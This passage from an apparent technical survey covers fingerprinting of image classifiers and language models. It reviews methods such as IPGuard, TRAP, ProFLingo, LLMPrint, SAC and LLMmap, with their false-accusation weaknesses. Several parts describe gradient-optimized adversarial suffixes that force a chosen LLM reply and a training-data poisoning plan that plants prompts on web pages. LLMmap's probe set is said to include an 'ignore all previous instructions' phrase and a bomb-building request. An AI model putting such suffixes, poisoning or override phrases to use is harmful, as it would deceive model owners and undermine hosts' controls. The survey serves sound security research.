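| Classifiers for ten ImageNet classes | 30% | 46% | 73–94% |
| Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition | 28.5% | 36% | 68% |

At the average threshold, false claims succeeded against every method tested. On CIFAR-10, making the images took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten helper models. The accuser's model could also be clearly worse than the supposed copy. A source model with 75% accuracy was enough to accuse a classifier with 86% accuracy at the average threshold.

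The judge can guard against this by testing the pictures on independent models that the accuser did not choose. If those models also match, the pictures are not evidence of copying. An accuser with access to the judge's models could design pictures that do not match them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. Another option is to register only the model and have the judge make the fingerprint if there is a dispute. For conferrable examples, the judge would then have to train all the copies and reference models.

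Innocent developers can also use adversarial training to reduce false matches. In one CIFAR-10 test, it lowered the false matching rate from 94% to 33%, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Adversarial training also hid real copies in Lukas and colleagues' tests, so a judge can't treat its use as evidence of guilt or innocence.

### Fixing the answer in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to methods such as ModelDiff, which compare patterns in two models' outputs instead of looking for shared mistakes. The accuser makes pictures unusually easy to classify, so that independent models all answer correctly with high confidence and therefore look alike. On a collection of dog pictures, the average ModelDiff distance between the source and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real derivatives.

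Shao and colleagues blame the fact that owners can register whatever outputs the source model produces. In FIT-Print, the owner first chooses a target, such as a 16 × 16 black-and-white logo, which gives 256 bits. The owner then alters a set of pictures until the source model's outputs match those bits, and registers the model, the pictures and the target together.

In one version, each bit comes from a pair of pictures, an original and an altered copy. The examiner computes the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities for the two. The bit is +1 if the similarity is at least 0.92 and −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the alterations until the source and several known derivatives give the right bits. A second version covers different blocks of a picture and derives the bits from how covering each one changes the model's uncertainty.

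The examiner flags a suspect if the share of wrong bits is below 0.316, which allows up to 80 errors. If an unrelated model's bits were like coin flips, it would make 128 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Eighty errors would be six standard deviations below the average:

P(errors ≤ 80) = Σ C(256, d) × 0.5^256, for d from 0 to 80, < 10⁻⁹

Fingerprints usually lack this kind of guarantee, which watermarks have. But the guarantee depends on the coin-flip assumption, which one of the published results contradicts. In the first version, when the suspect returned only labels, independent models got an average of 37% of the bits wrong, or about 94 errors. If the assumption held, even one model with so few errors would be very rare.

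The measured results were still good. Shao and colleagues made 48 derivatives of four source models by copying, fine-tuning, pruning, extraction and transfer learning. With access to probabilities, both versions detected all 48, though only eight of these came from extraction. Neither version flagged any of the 144 pairings of a source with a derivative of a different source, whereas IPGuard flagged 31% of them. These pairings reuse the same 48 derivatives, and even 144 separate models would only have shown that the false positive rate was below about 2%.

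The researchers also tested what a dishonest accuser could do by optimizing the pictures on independent models to make the target transfer. The share of wrong bits on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. But they offer no proof that every such attack will fail, and the formula for the first version suggests a simple one. The accuser leaves the picture unchanged where the target bit is +1 and replaces it with a picture from another class where the bit is −1. Any accurate classifier for the task would then reproduce the target. A judge could reject pairs that look different, but the attack of Liu and colleagues changes most models' answers while leaving the picture recognizable. The registry would therefore need a strict limit on the alterations as well as a fixed target, and no such registry exists yet.

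## Optimized prompts that draw a chosen answer from one language model

The language-model version of an adversarial example is a string of tokens that makes a model give a reply the examiner chose in advance. The examiner starts with an ordinary request x and a target reply y, then searches for the string s that does best on this objective:

maximize log p(y | x, s)

Here p is the probability that the source model gives to the whole reply when it reads the request and the string together. An image optimizer can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but tokens are discrete, so this search has to swap whole tokens. It uses the source's gradients to guess which swaps will raise p, so the examiner needs the source's weights. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call this approach targeted fingerprinting. Untargeted methods compare models' answers to prompts that aren't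 tuned to any one model.

The added string can also mean something, a problem that pixel noise mostly avoids. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) found in *TRAP* that an unrestricted search for a string that produces "314" tends to include hints such as "thirty-one", "XIV" or "quatorze". Any capable model might use such a hint to answer "314", so a match would be weak evidence of where the model came from.

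### TRAP

TRAP asks for a random number because independent models then have no correct answer to agree on.

1. The examiner draws a target at random, such as 314.
2. The examiner writes a request for a random string of three digits and searches for a 20-token suffix that makes the source answer 314. The search skips tokens related to a list of 445 words that might suggest a number, including months, "triangle" and "octopus".
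3. The examiner sends the request and suffix to the suspect model and checks whether it answers 314.

Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of three chat models and collected ten replies per suffix. They also sent the suffixes to nine other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The table gives the detection rate for a single reply.

| Digits in target | Llama-2-7B-chat | Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | Reported false positive rate |
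|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 100% | 96.0% | 0.10–0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.01–0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 96.0% | 75.5% | 0.001% |

Longer targets are harder to match by accident, but it is also harder to make the source model produce every digit. The 0.001% for five digits is the theoretical chance of an accidental match, 1 in 100,000. The word list reduced false positives. For Llama-2-7B-chat with four digits, the false positive rate was 0.13% when the search excluded the full list, 1.35% when it excluded only digits, and 3.82% when it excluded nothing.

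The host's settings can hide a match. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperatures below 1, Llama-2-7B-chat still gave its four-digit target at least 81% of the time. The suffixes worked less well at a temperature of 2, but the model also failed to produce any four-digit number in 35% of its replies. A more realistic obstacle is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a host puts before the user's message. Gubri and colleagues tried eight alternatives to Llama's default system prompt, and some made the suffixes much less effective. A missing match is therefore poor evidence that a service isn't using the source model.

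### The chance of an accidental match

Language models produce some numbers more often than others. When asked for four random digits, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always output 1234. The probability that an unrelated model gives the target may therefore differ from the 1 in 1,000 expected if it picked uniformly from the strings 000 to 999.

Drawing the target at random protects against this on average. Suppose an unrelated model gives the number a with probability q(a). Averaged over all possible targets, the chance of a match is:

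Σ (1/1000) × q(a) = 1/1000

This holds for any set of preferences, because the probabilities q(a) add up to 1. In a real dispute, however, the examiner has only a few targets. If the suspect answers 427 a fifth of the time and the target is 427, the chance of a match is 20%. The formula also assumes, not always correctly, that the suffix contains no hint of the target. One suffix from a search that excluded only digits contained "forty sevenones" and "XIII", and consistently led Guanaco-13B to answer 4713, the target for a different model.

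The examiner therefore has to measure the baseline by sending the same suffixes to reference models. Suppose the examiner sends ten different three-digit suffixes and flags any suspect that matches on at least two. If the matches are independent, the chance of flagging an unrelated model is:

- about 1 in 22,000 with the theoretical baseline of 0.1%
- about 1 in 340 with a baseline of 0.83%, the highest rate in the table
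- about 1 in 17 with a baseline of 4%, the rate at which Guanaco-7B gave Vicuna-7B's targets

Sending one suffix ten times would not provide ten independent chances to match.

### ProFLingo

TRAP tests for one exact model, whereas Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed the prompts in *ProFLingo* to keep working after someone fine-tunes the source model. They wrote 50 common-sense questions with a wrong answer for each. For "Where does the sun rise?", the wrong answer is that it rises in the north. They then searched for a 32-token prefix that makes the source model give the wrong answer.

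The search uses only fragments of words and excludes the target's keyword, so that the prefix contains no argument for the target answer. It also optimizes each prefix for two prompt templates at once. A template is the fixed text that a service wraps around a user's message, and derivatives often have their own. The examiner then measures the target response rate, which is the share of the 50 questions that get the target answer. A model that samples its answers at random gets three tries per question.

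| | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned derivatives | 18–58% | 14–32% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| Other models from the same developer | 6% and 10% | 70% |

Every derivative ranked above every unrelated model. A standard search without the restrictions on the prefix did about as well on Llama's derivatives, but one unrelated model, Phi-2, reached 16%, close to the weakest derivative's 20%.

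ProFLingo did worst on the developers' own chat versions, matching on 18% of questions for Llama-2-7b-chat and 14% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because large developers fine-tune more intensively than anyone else can afford to. If unrelated models match on 4% of questions, the chance of seven or more matches out of 50, as with the Mistral model, is about 0.4%. That is reasonable evidence that the model is related to its base, but the baseline can vary considerably between models, since the unrelated Phi-2 matched on 16% of questions in the Llama-2 test.

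Mistral-7B-v0.2 matched more than twice as often as any of the fine-tuned derivatives, although Jin and colleagues treat it as a separately trained model. They attribute the match to similar training, structure or data, and argue that the match does no harm because only the original developer could make such a similar model. The detection was correct if v0.2 started from v0.1's weights; otherwise, ProFLingo can detect similarities in how models were made as well as shared weights.

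In a test of deliberately aggressive fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b, the fingerprint's match rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the rate never fell below 24% in a run of 240,000. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that deleting a few characters from the prompts can also disable them, and *CTCC* (2025) found noticeably fewer matches after quantizing the model's weights to 4 bits.

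### RoFL

In *RAFP*, originally called RoFL, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to find prompts on which fine-tuning would have little effect. They use strings of tokens to which the source model assigns very low probability. They record the model's reply to each prompt rather than choosing one themselves, then adjust the prompt to make that reply more probable.

The reasoning is that fine-tuning data contain almost no text like this, so training has little reason to change the reply. For a single training step on n examples, they derive this limit on how much the log-probability of the reply can change:

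Δ ≤ ηL² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)) + a remainder of order η²

Here η is the size of the training step, L is an upper limit on the gradients, and ρ is the share of training prompts that are as unlikely as the fingerprint. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is small when ρ is small and n is large. But the proof assumes that the effects of ordinary training examples on the fingerprint cancel out on average, which is a large part of what needs to be proved. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the changes can add up.

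The more convincing evidence comes from experiments that optimized each prompt on both the source model and some fine-tuned variants, much as work on conferrable examples used extracted copies. Tsai and colleagues tested nine public derivatives of Llama-2-7B, including Chinese, Japanese and medical models, and counted any match as a detection. Prompts optimized on the source alone detected four of the nine. Adding one fine-tuned variant raised this to seven, and adding two raised it to nine, although the match rates ranged from 20% to 100%.

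None of five unrelated models matched, but five are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). In a larger set of tests on derivatives that the researchers made themselves, the average match rate was at least 92% for each of four source models. The rate for Llama-2-7B was still 100% after three successive rounds of fine-tuning. Quantizing the model to 4 bits lowered the match rate substantially, but also made the model much less accurate.

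The developer can register the prompts before release by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one, which proves that the prompt existed by that date without revealing it. Tsai and colleagues point out that a dishonest accuser could put a strange prompt and reply on many public web pages, register them, and wait for a developer to collect those pages as training data. If the model memorizes the reply, the accuser has a prompt that works on the model and a registration older than the developer's. Removing duplicate pages from the training data and using longer replies make this attack harder.

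### LLMPrint

The methods described so far check for an exact reply or a particular wrong answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from the laboratory that developed IPGuard, introduced LLMPrint in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. It checks which of two words a model is more likely to output. The first word of a reply is like a classifier's label, with one class for every token in the vocabulary, so there is a decision boundary between any two words.

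The examiner picks two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and searches for a suffix to the request "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". The search minimizes:

−log S(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂| + β × max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the source's logits for the two words, and the sum covers all other tokens. S(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the first word's share of the pair's combined probability when its logit exceeds the second word's by m. The first term favors the first word, the second keeps that preference slight, and the third limits the probability of other tokens.

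For α below 0.5, the first two terms balance at a gap of ln((1 − α)/α). At α = 0.25, the source would prefer the first word by three to one. Hu and colleagues used α = 0.5, which puts the ideal gap at zero, where the source prefers neither word. Preferences this slight can easily flip in a derivative, so LLMPrint relies on the total over 300 pairs.

The examiner calculates the share of pairs on which the suspect prefers the same word as the source. To set the threshold, Hu and colleagues measured this share for 13 unrelated models and added 1.64 standard deviations to the average, which should give a false positive rate of about 5% if the shares follow a normal distribution. If the service reveals token probabilities, the test takes 300 queries. If it returns only text, the examiner collects 100 replies to each prompt and counts how often each word comes first, which takes 30,000 queries.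 A tie counts as a preference for the first word in the pair, even if the suspect never gave either word, so some matches don't reflect its preferences.

The researchers tested 693 public derivatives of five source models. Using text alone, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned derivatives, depending on the source, and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. The false positive rate was at most 1.5%. Results were similar for two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-14B. LLMPrint also detected 64 of 70 merged models that other developers had made from Llama-3-8B.

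The false positive rates are less certain than they would be with hundreds of independent models. The hundreds of unrelated models for each source were all derivatives of the other four sources, and models derived from the same source are likely to give similar answers. The threshold may also be unreliable. In one test, collecting 200 replies per prompt instead of 100 raised the false positive rate to 9.3%, even though more replies should only make the estimated preferences more accurate.

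Hu and colleagues attribute LLMPrint's missed derivatives to damage from fine-tuning or quantization, because many of them had lost accuracy on standard tests. The average loss ranged from about 5 percentage points for one source to 22 for another. To show that damage was the cause, they would also need to report how much accuracy the detected derivatives lost.

### Whose weights, and which models

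All four methods need the source model's weights to make the prompts, but they need only text from the suspect model. Anyone can therefore fingerprint a model with public weights, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can fingerprint a closed one. A customer who wants to check that a service runs a particular closed model needs the developer's help to make these prompts.

| Method | Other models needed to make the prompts | A match suggests | Queries to the suspect |
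|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | None | The exact model | 1 or more |
| ProFLingo | None | The source's family | 50–150 |
| RoFL | Two fine-tuned variants | The source's family | About 10–50 |
| LLMPrint | None | The source's family | 300 with probabilities, 30,000 without |

TRAP's precision comes from running the search for longer than usual, so that the suffix fits the peculiarities of one model. Suffixes that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never drew the target answer from the 13-billion-parameter version trained on the same data. This makes TRAP better suited to detecting substitutions than to settling licensing disputes. When Hu and colleagues retested TRAP, it detected only 60% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuned derivatives.

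The same retest found that TRAP wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated models, compared with less than 1% in the original paper. The decision rule might explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used three-digit targets but don't state how many matches they required. If they sent 100 suffixes and accepted a single match, a baseline match rate of 0.83% per suffix would flag 57% of unrelated models.

The family methods have the opposite limitation. LLMPrint is designed to treat a model and its quantized copy as the same, so a customer can't use it to find out which of the two a service is running. Most of these prompts also look like gibberish, so a host can easily filter them out.

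## Test suites and ordinary images for comparing two classifiers

Software engineers often check whether two programs behave alike by running both on the same test suite, and several methods compare image classifiers in a similar way. The examiner gives both models the same pictures and calculates a distance between their outputs. A distance below some threshold is evidence of copying. A distance can use more of the output than a count of matching labels does, and some distances work even when the two models have different classes. Some test suites contain only ordinary photographs, which are harder for a host to filter out than gibberish prompts.

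### DeepJudge

In *Copy, Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that no single measure can handle every way of copying a model. Their method, DeepJudge, combines up to six distances, depending on how much of the suspect model the examiner can inspect.

| Distance | What it compares | Access to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Labels |
| Jensen-Shannon | Class probabilities | Probabilities |
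| Neuron output | How strongly single neurons respond | Internal values |
| Neuron activation | Whether single neurons pass a set level | Internal values |
| Layer output | The responses of a whole layer | Internal values |
| Layer activation | Neuron activation, averaged over a layer | Internal values |

With black-box access, the examiner can use only the first two:

1. Choose pictures that the source classifies with high confidence.
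2. Alter each picture to make the source misclassify it. The default is projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes several small steps.
3. Give the altered pictures to both models and calculate the distances.
4. Do the same with independent models to set a threshold for each distance.
5. Flag the suspect if more than half of the distances are below their thresholds. With two distances, both must be.

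An examiner who can inspect the suspect model's internals builds a different set of tests, one for each neuron. Each test is an image altered until that neuron in the source model responds more strongly than it does to any training image.

The robustness distance is |A(suspect) − A(source)|, where A is the share of the altered pictures that a model classifies correctly. The source gets nearly all of them wrong, so the distance is roughly the suspect's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was between 0 and 0.32 for fine-tuned and pruned copies, depending on the kind of copy, and about 0.92 for independent models. Both black-box distances placed all 30 copies closer to the source than any of the 24 independent models, which were of the same type as the source.

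The thresholds are less rigorous than they look. Chen and colleagues use a t-test to calculate a lower limit from the independent models' distances, then multiply it by 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the limit before multiplication is 0.907, which is so close to the independent models' average that it would probably flag about a quarter of them. Nearly all the protection against false accusations comes from the factor of 0.9, which they chose by experiment. They also tested the method on the same independent models they used to set the thresholds.

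DeepJudge detected some extracted copies too. Chen and colleagues argue that a thief faces a dilemma, because a better copy resembles the source more closely and is easier to detect. The robustness distance fell as two of the three extraction attacks progressed, but the argument doesn't hold across different attacks. On CIFAR-10, a copy with 74% accuracy had a distance of 0.72, while one with 67% accuracy had a distance of 0.14. An independent model that adversarial examples fool easily could also have a small distance and be mistaken for a copy, because the measure compares how many pictures the models get wrong and ignores which wrong labels they give.

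Adversarial training hid a copy from the black-box test by raising its robustness distance to 0.94, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy by about ten percentage points. The four internal distances still detected the copy, and the black-box test worked again when the examiner started from pictures the source classified with low confidence.

### Models with different classes

If someone retrains a stolen animal classifier to recognize flowers, the two models have no labels in common. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead compares how each model's outputs change when a picture is altered. The examiner pairs ordinary pictures with altered versions and measures the cosine distance between the model's outputs for each pair. This gives a list of distances for each model, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists.

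Suppose the source's distances for three pairs are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. A derivative with distances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 has a similarity of 0.99, and an independent model with distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 has a similarity of 0.50. The models' classes can differ in name and number, because each distance involves only one model.

The altered pictures need to change the source's output a great deal, each in a different way. Li and colleagues therefore search for pictures that maximize the average distance within pairs plus half the average distance between the source's outputs for different altered pictures. The threshold is the highest similarity of any reference model.

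ModelDiff tested its method on ModelReuse, a benchmark of 114 models. Most were dog and flower classifiers built from two ImageNet networks by transfer learning, sometimes followed by pruning, quantization, distillation or extraction. Each of 144 related pairs counted as a success only if its similarity was higher than that of all 71 unrelated pairs used for comparison. The method succeeded on 132 pairs, or 91.7%. The 12 failures were the 12 pairs with extracted copies, which were trained from scratch using a different type of network.

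Li and colleagues also looked for models in 20,000 Android apps and found 35 that they could compare with a public network called MobileNet-V2. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names tended to be closer to it, but the researchers didn't know where any of the models had come from.

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, extended the comparison from chosen pairs to every pair of pictures. Their method, SAC (for "sample correlation"), fills a table with the cosine similarity Cᵢⱼ between a model's outputs for pictures i and j. With n pictures, the distance between two models is the average difference between their tables:

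D = (1/n²) × Σ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(source)|

The table records which pictures a model treats as similar, regardless of the labels it assigns them. One version of SAC avoids easy pictures by using training pictures that the source model and several copies trained by the owner all misclassify. The other version pastes a patch of one picture into another, which makes the pictures harder to classify and requires no extra models.

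| CIFAR-10 | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC, misclassified pictures | SAC, patched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, copies extracted from labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC, same with adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Seconds to make the fingerprint | 456 | 25,537 | 2,380 | 4 |

SAC can also work when a service returns only labels. Guan and colleagues turn each label into a list of probabilities, with most of the probability on the predicted class and the rest spread evenly. Each entry in the table then has one of two values, depending on whether the model gave the two pictures the same label. This was enough to detect copies that kept the original classes. But for copies whose layers had all been retrained for new classes, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.0, so every independent model looked closer to the source than any real copy did. *Sample Correlation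 for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) later applied the method to face recognition.

Zest (2022) compares explanations of two models' answers. The examiner hides different regions of a picture and estimates how much each region contributes to a model's output. Two models count as close if the same regions matter to both. Each picture needs many partly hidden versions, so Zest takes at least 1,000 queries.

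### Natural images only

In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) compare classifiers using unaltered pictures. They took 35 public ImageNet classifiers and made variants by fine-tuning, pruning and lowering the precision of the weights. For other variants, they left the model unchanged but altered every picture before the model received it, for example by compressing it. They kept only variants that lost less than 15% of the original's accuracy, for a total of 1,081 models.

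An examiner who already has every variant can identify a model by elimination. The examiner chooses the photograph that should rule out the most candidates, sees the model's answer, and chooses the next. The examiner needed at most three queries to confirm or reject a guess, and at most five to pick the right original from all 35.

If the suspect is an unknown variant, its answers may not match any model exactly, so the examiner needs a distance. Maho and colleagues reduce each answer to whether it is right or wrong. They then measure how much knowing this about the source reveals about the suspect:

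D = 1 − I(Y, Z) / min(H(Y), H(Z))

Y is 1 when the source is right and 0 otherwise, and Z is the same for the suspect. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a value is. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one value reduces the entropy of the other. The distance is 0 for an exact copy and 1 if the two models' successes are unrelated.

Suppose the source classifies 30 of 100 test pictures correctly:

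| Suspect | Right on the source's 30 successes | Right on the source's 70 failures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 27 | 7 | 0.48 |
| Independent model | 25 | 35 | 0.91 |

The examiner needs both pictures that the source classifies correctly and pictures that it misclassifies. If the source is wrong on all of them, Y never changes and so gives no information about Z. At a false positive rate of 5%, tests with 100 misclassified pictures detected only 0.1% of the variants, and tests with 100 correctly classified pictures detected 0.6%. Tests with 30 correctly classified and 70 misclassified pictures detected about 91%.

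Maho and colleagues compared their method with IPGuard using 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%. IPGuard detected 66.9% of the variants. Their method, which uses natural images, detected 79.4% with randomly chosen images and 95.2% with the images that known models disagreed about most. Choosing images by disagreement requires many other classifiers, but an owner with only the source model could use the 30/70 mix, which detected 91.1%.

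| Change to the model or its input | IPGuard | Natural images, best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half-precision weights | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing the picture | 100% | 98.8% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.5% | 94.1% |
| Equalizing the contrast | 27.3% | 100% |
| Reducing the number of colors | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Combining answers for noisy versions of the picture | 26.1% | 85.6% |

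The comparison is somewhat unfair to IPGuard because Maho and colleagues made its images with a faster attack that looks for very small changes, which may leave the images too close to the decision boundary. The false positive rate was measured on 36,754 pairs of unrelated models, but these pairs involve only 35 original models. Six of the 35 share one design, EfficientNet-b0, which makes the test harder because the method has to tell them apart.

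Maho and colleagues also tried open-set identification, in which the examiner knew 30 of the original models but not the other five. They allowed at most 5% of unknown models to be mistaken for known ones. The method correctly named 81% of the variants of known models with 100 queries and 92% with 500. It would not work on a task that classifiers get almost perfectly right, because they would make too few mistakes to compare. The researchers assumed that the host could not train a new model, so they didn't test extracted copies.

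### Queries, representation and detection

Godinot and colleagues point out that all these methods have the same three parts. The examiner chooses queries, turns each classifier's answers into a representation, and applies a detection rule to the two representations.

| Method | Queries | Representation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Pictures near the boundary | Labels | Share that match |
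| ModelDiff | Pictures paired with altered versions | Distance within each pair | Cosine similarity |
| SAC | Misclassified or patched pictures | Similarity between all pairs of answers | Average difference |
| FBI | Natural pictures of mixed difficulty | Right or wrong | Mutual information |

The parts of these fingerprinting methods are largely interchangeable. Godinot and colleagues combined parts of IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and Zest to make about 100 new methods, many of them worse than the originals. One of the better changes was to start IPGuard's search from images that the source model misclassifies, which raised its true positive rate on ModelReuse by about ten percentage points.

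The framework also helps explain why published comparisons are hard to interpret. SAC differs from IPGuard in all three parts, so its better results don't show whether the correlations matter or whether misclassified pictures would work as well with a simpler representation.

### Checking for shared mistakes

Godinot and colleagues built a baseline that only checks whether the suspect repeats the source's mistakes, to find out how much the more elaborate methods add. They call it the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The examiner picks a picture that the source misclassifies and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong label, as an exact copy always will.

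For a different model, they prove a lower bound on the chance that one such picture separates it from the source:

P(different labels | source wrong) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Here α and α′ are the accuracies of the source and the suspect, and δ is the share of all inputs on which their labels differ. If both models are 95% accurate and differ on 8% of inputs, the bound is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 60%. A random input would separate them only 8% of the time.

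Out of 1,000 pictures, the source and suspect models disagree on 80, and each misclassifies 50. When they disagree on a picture that the source gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which can happen at most 50 times. At least 30 of the 80 disagreements must therefore be on pictures the source gets wrong, so the models disagree on at least 60% of the source's 50 mistakes.

With 100 such pictures, this suspect would repeat at most 40 of the mistakes on average. If the examiner flagged any model that repeated at least 50, the chance of flagging this one would be at most about 3%. But the guarantee weakens when models make similar mistakes, as strong models often do. If the two models differed on only 6% of inputs, the bound would be 20%, and at 5% or less it would guarantee nothing.

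The bound also applies to any model that isn't identical to the source, including a derivative. A fine-tuned copy that differs from the source on 8% of inputs would be separated from it as often as an independent model that differs on 8%. Reference models are therefore still needed.

### Results with 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues tested the methods on ModelReuse and on SACBench, their name for the CIFAR-10 models from Guan and colleagues' paper. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%. "Random pictures" means comparing the models on ordinary pictures that were not selected for difficulty.

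| How the copy was made | IPGuard | ModelDiff | SAC | Zest | Random pictures | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transfer learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 48% | 100% |
| Pruning | 94% | 94% | 92% | 86% | 71% | 91% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 64% | 59% | 81% | 74% | 46% | 78% |
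| Extraction from labels | 12% | 14% | 59% | 38% | 7% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels, with adversarial training | 2% | 16% | 100% | 29% | 6% | 92% |

The baseline did about as well as the best published methods on most kinds of copy. SAC did better on extracted copies, especially those made from labels, so its added complexity may be useful there. But it still missed 41% of the ordinary copies extracted from labels, which are the kind someone could make using a service that returns only labels.

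SAC detects extracted copies more easily in the last row than in the row above, more likely because the rows cover different models than because of the adversarial training. Only SACBench includes extraction with adversarial training, while the row above also includes copies from ModelReuse, which is harder for SAC.

Most methods improved up to 50 or 100 queries and then leveled off, but ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400. Godinot and colleagues suggest that with more images, the representations of all models become more similar, whether or not the models are related.

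### What the benchmarks leave out

Comparing labels on random pictures is enough to detect most quantized and fine-tuned copies, so Godinot and colleagues consider these tasks solved and argue that including them in an average score hides the differences between methods. They also distinguish recognizing a slightly altered copy from recognizing an extracted one. Extraction takes the thief much more effort and leaves the examiner with much less evidence, so a single score for both is a poor measure of performance on either task.

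Fine-tuning is not a solved problem, at least when the examiner uses IPGuard. The 100% in the table comes only from SACBench's CIFAR-10 models. IPGuard detected almost none of the fully fine-tuned ImageNet models in Maho and colleagues' test, and it did just as badly on CIFAR-100 in the IPCert experiment. Detection probably depends more on how much fine-tuning changes the copy than on whether the copy was fine-tuned at all.

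SACBench is also especially easy for methods that look at the source's mistakes, including SAC, which the SACBench paper also introduced. Godinot and colleagues measured how often the models in each pair gave different labels to pictures that the source misclassified. In SACBench, the rates for related and unrelated pairs were well separated and varied little within each group, while in ModelReuse the two groups overlapped considerably. This helps explain why SAC had a perfect AUC for copies extracted from labels in its original test but missed many of them in the combined test.

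Neither benchmark includes a host who alters the incoming pictures or adds noise to the answers. Maho and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters, since reducing the number of colors in each picture hid most models from IPGuard. A host who knows how the method works could do more, for example by retraining a copy to stop repeating the source's mistakes, which might even make the copy more accurate.

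## Identifying a language model from its answers

An examiner can often identify the language model behind a service from its text replies alone. Creating optimized prompts such as TRAP's requires the source model's weights, so outsiders can't make them for closed models. But anyone who can query a list of candidate models can compare their replies with the service's and look for the closest match.

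Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested 42 models and found that few correctly gave their own name or developer. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. A host can also put a false name in the system prompt. Wrong answers can still be useful because different models make different mistakes. For example, Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi.

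### Eight crafted questions

LLMmap identifies a model from its replies to eight questions. A good question gets different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model, whatever system prompt and sampling settings the host uses. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 questions and built up their set one at a time, always adding the question that raised accuracy most. The final eight are of several types:

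- **Identity:** who created the model, and which model it is.
- **Training:** the size of its training dataset and the date its data end. Invented answers also help, since each model tends to invent its own.
- **Harmful requests:** how to build a bomb. Models word their refusals differently, and a system prompt rarely changes the wording.
- **Questions with an expected answer:** whether climate change is a pressing issue, and whether 9/11 was real.
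- **Mixed languages:** a greeting in French, English and Spanish.

Three of the questions also tell the model to ignore all previous instructions, which makes the replies depend less on the system prompt.

LLMmap then matches the replies to a model:

1. An embedding model turns each question and each reply into a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small network combines the vectors for each question and its reply into one vector of 384 numbers.
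3. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, combines the results for all eight questions into a single vector.
4. In the closed-set version, a final layer turns this vector into a score for each of the 42 models. In the open-set version, LLMmap compares the vector with a stored one for each known model and picks the closest.

The open-set version uses contrastive learning to keep a model's vectors close together under different settings. The examiner can add a new model by storing its vector, without retraining the network.

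Pasquini and colleagues trained the classifier on 75 simulated applications per model, with different system prompts and sampling settings. Some applications also added retrieved documents or asked the model to reason step by step. The test applications used different system prompts and templates from the training ones. The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, because it often confused that model with a fine-tuned derivative.

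### Building questions from the replies

LLMmap did much worse in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), which tested it with 18 system prompts, many far longer than typical LLMmap prompts. It identified the right model only 36.6% of the time when its stored vectors came from a single general system prompt. This is a harsh test because LLMmap normally averages vectors from many settings. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when the stored vectors came from all the other system prompts, but that test had only 12 candidate models instead of 27.

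AdaptPrint avoids fixed questions. It starts from what the service actually wrote and checks which candidate would have written something similar.

1. A helper language model writes a question about the service's own subject, such as shopping or databases. The question should have a fairly predictable answer, but not one that every model would word the same way.
2. The examiner sends the question to the service and to every candidate, and compares the replies.
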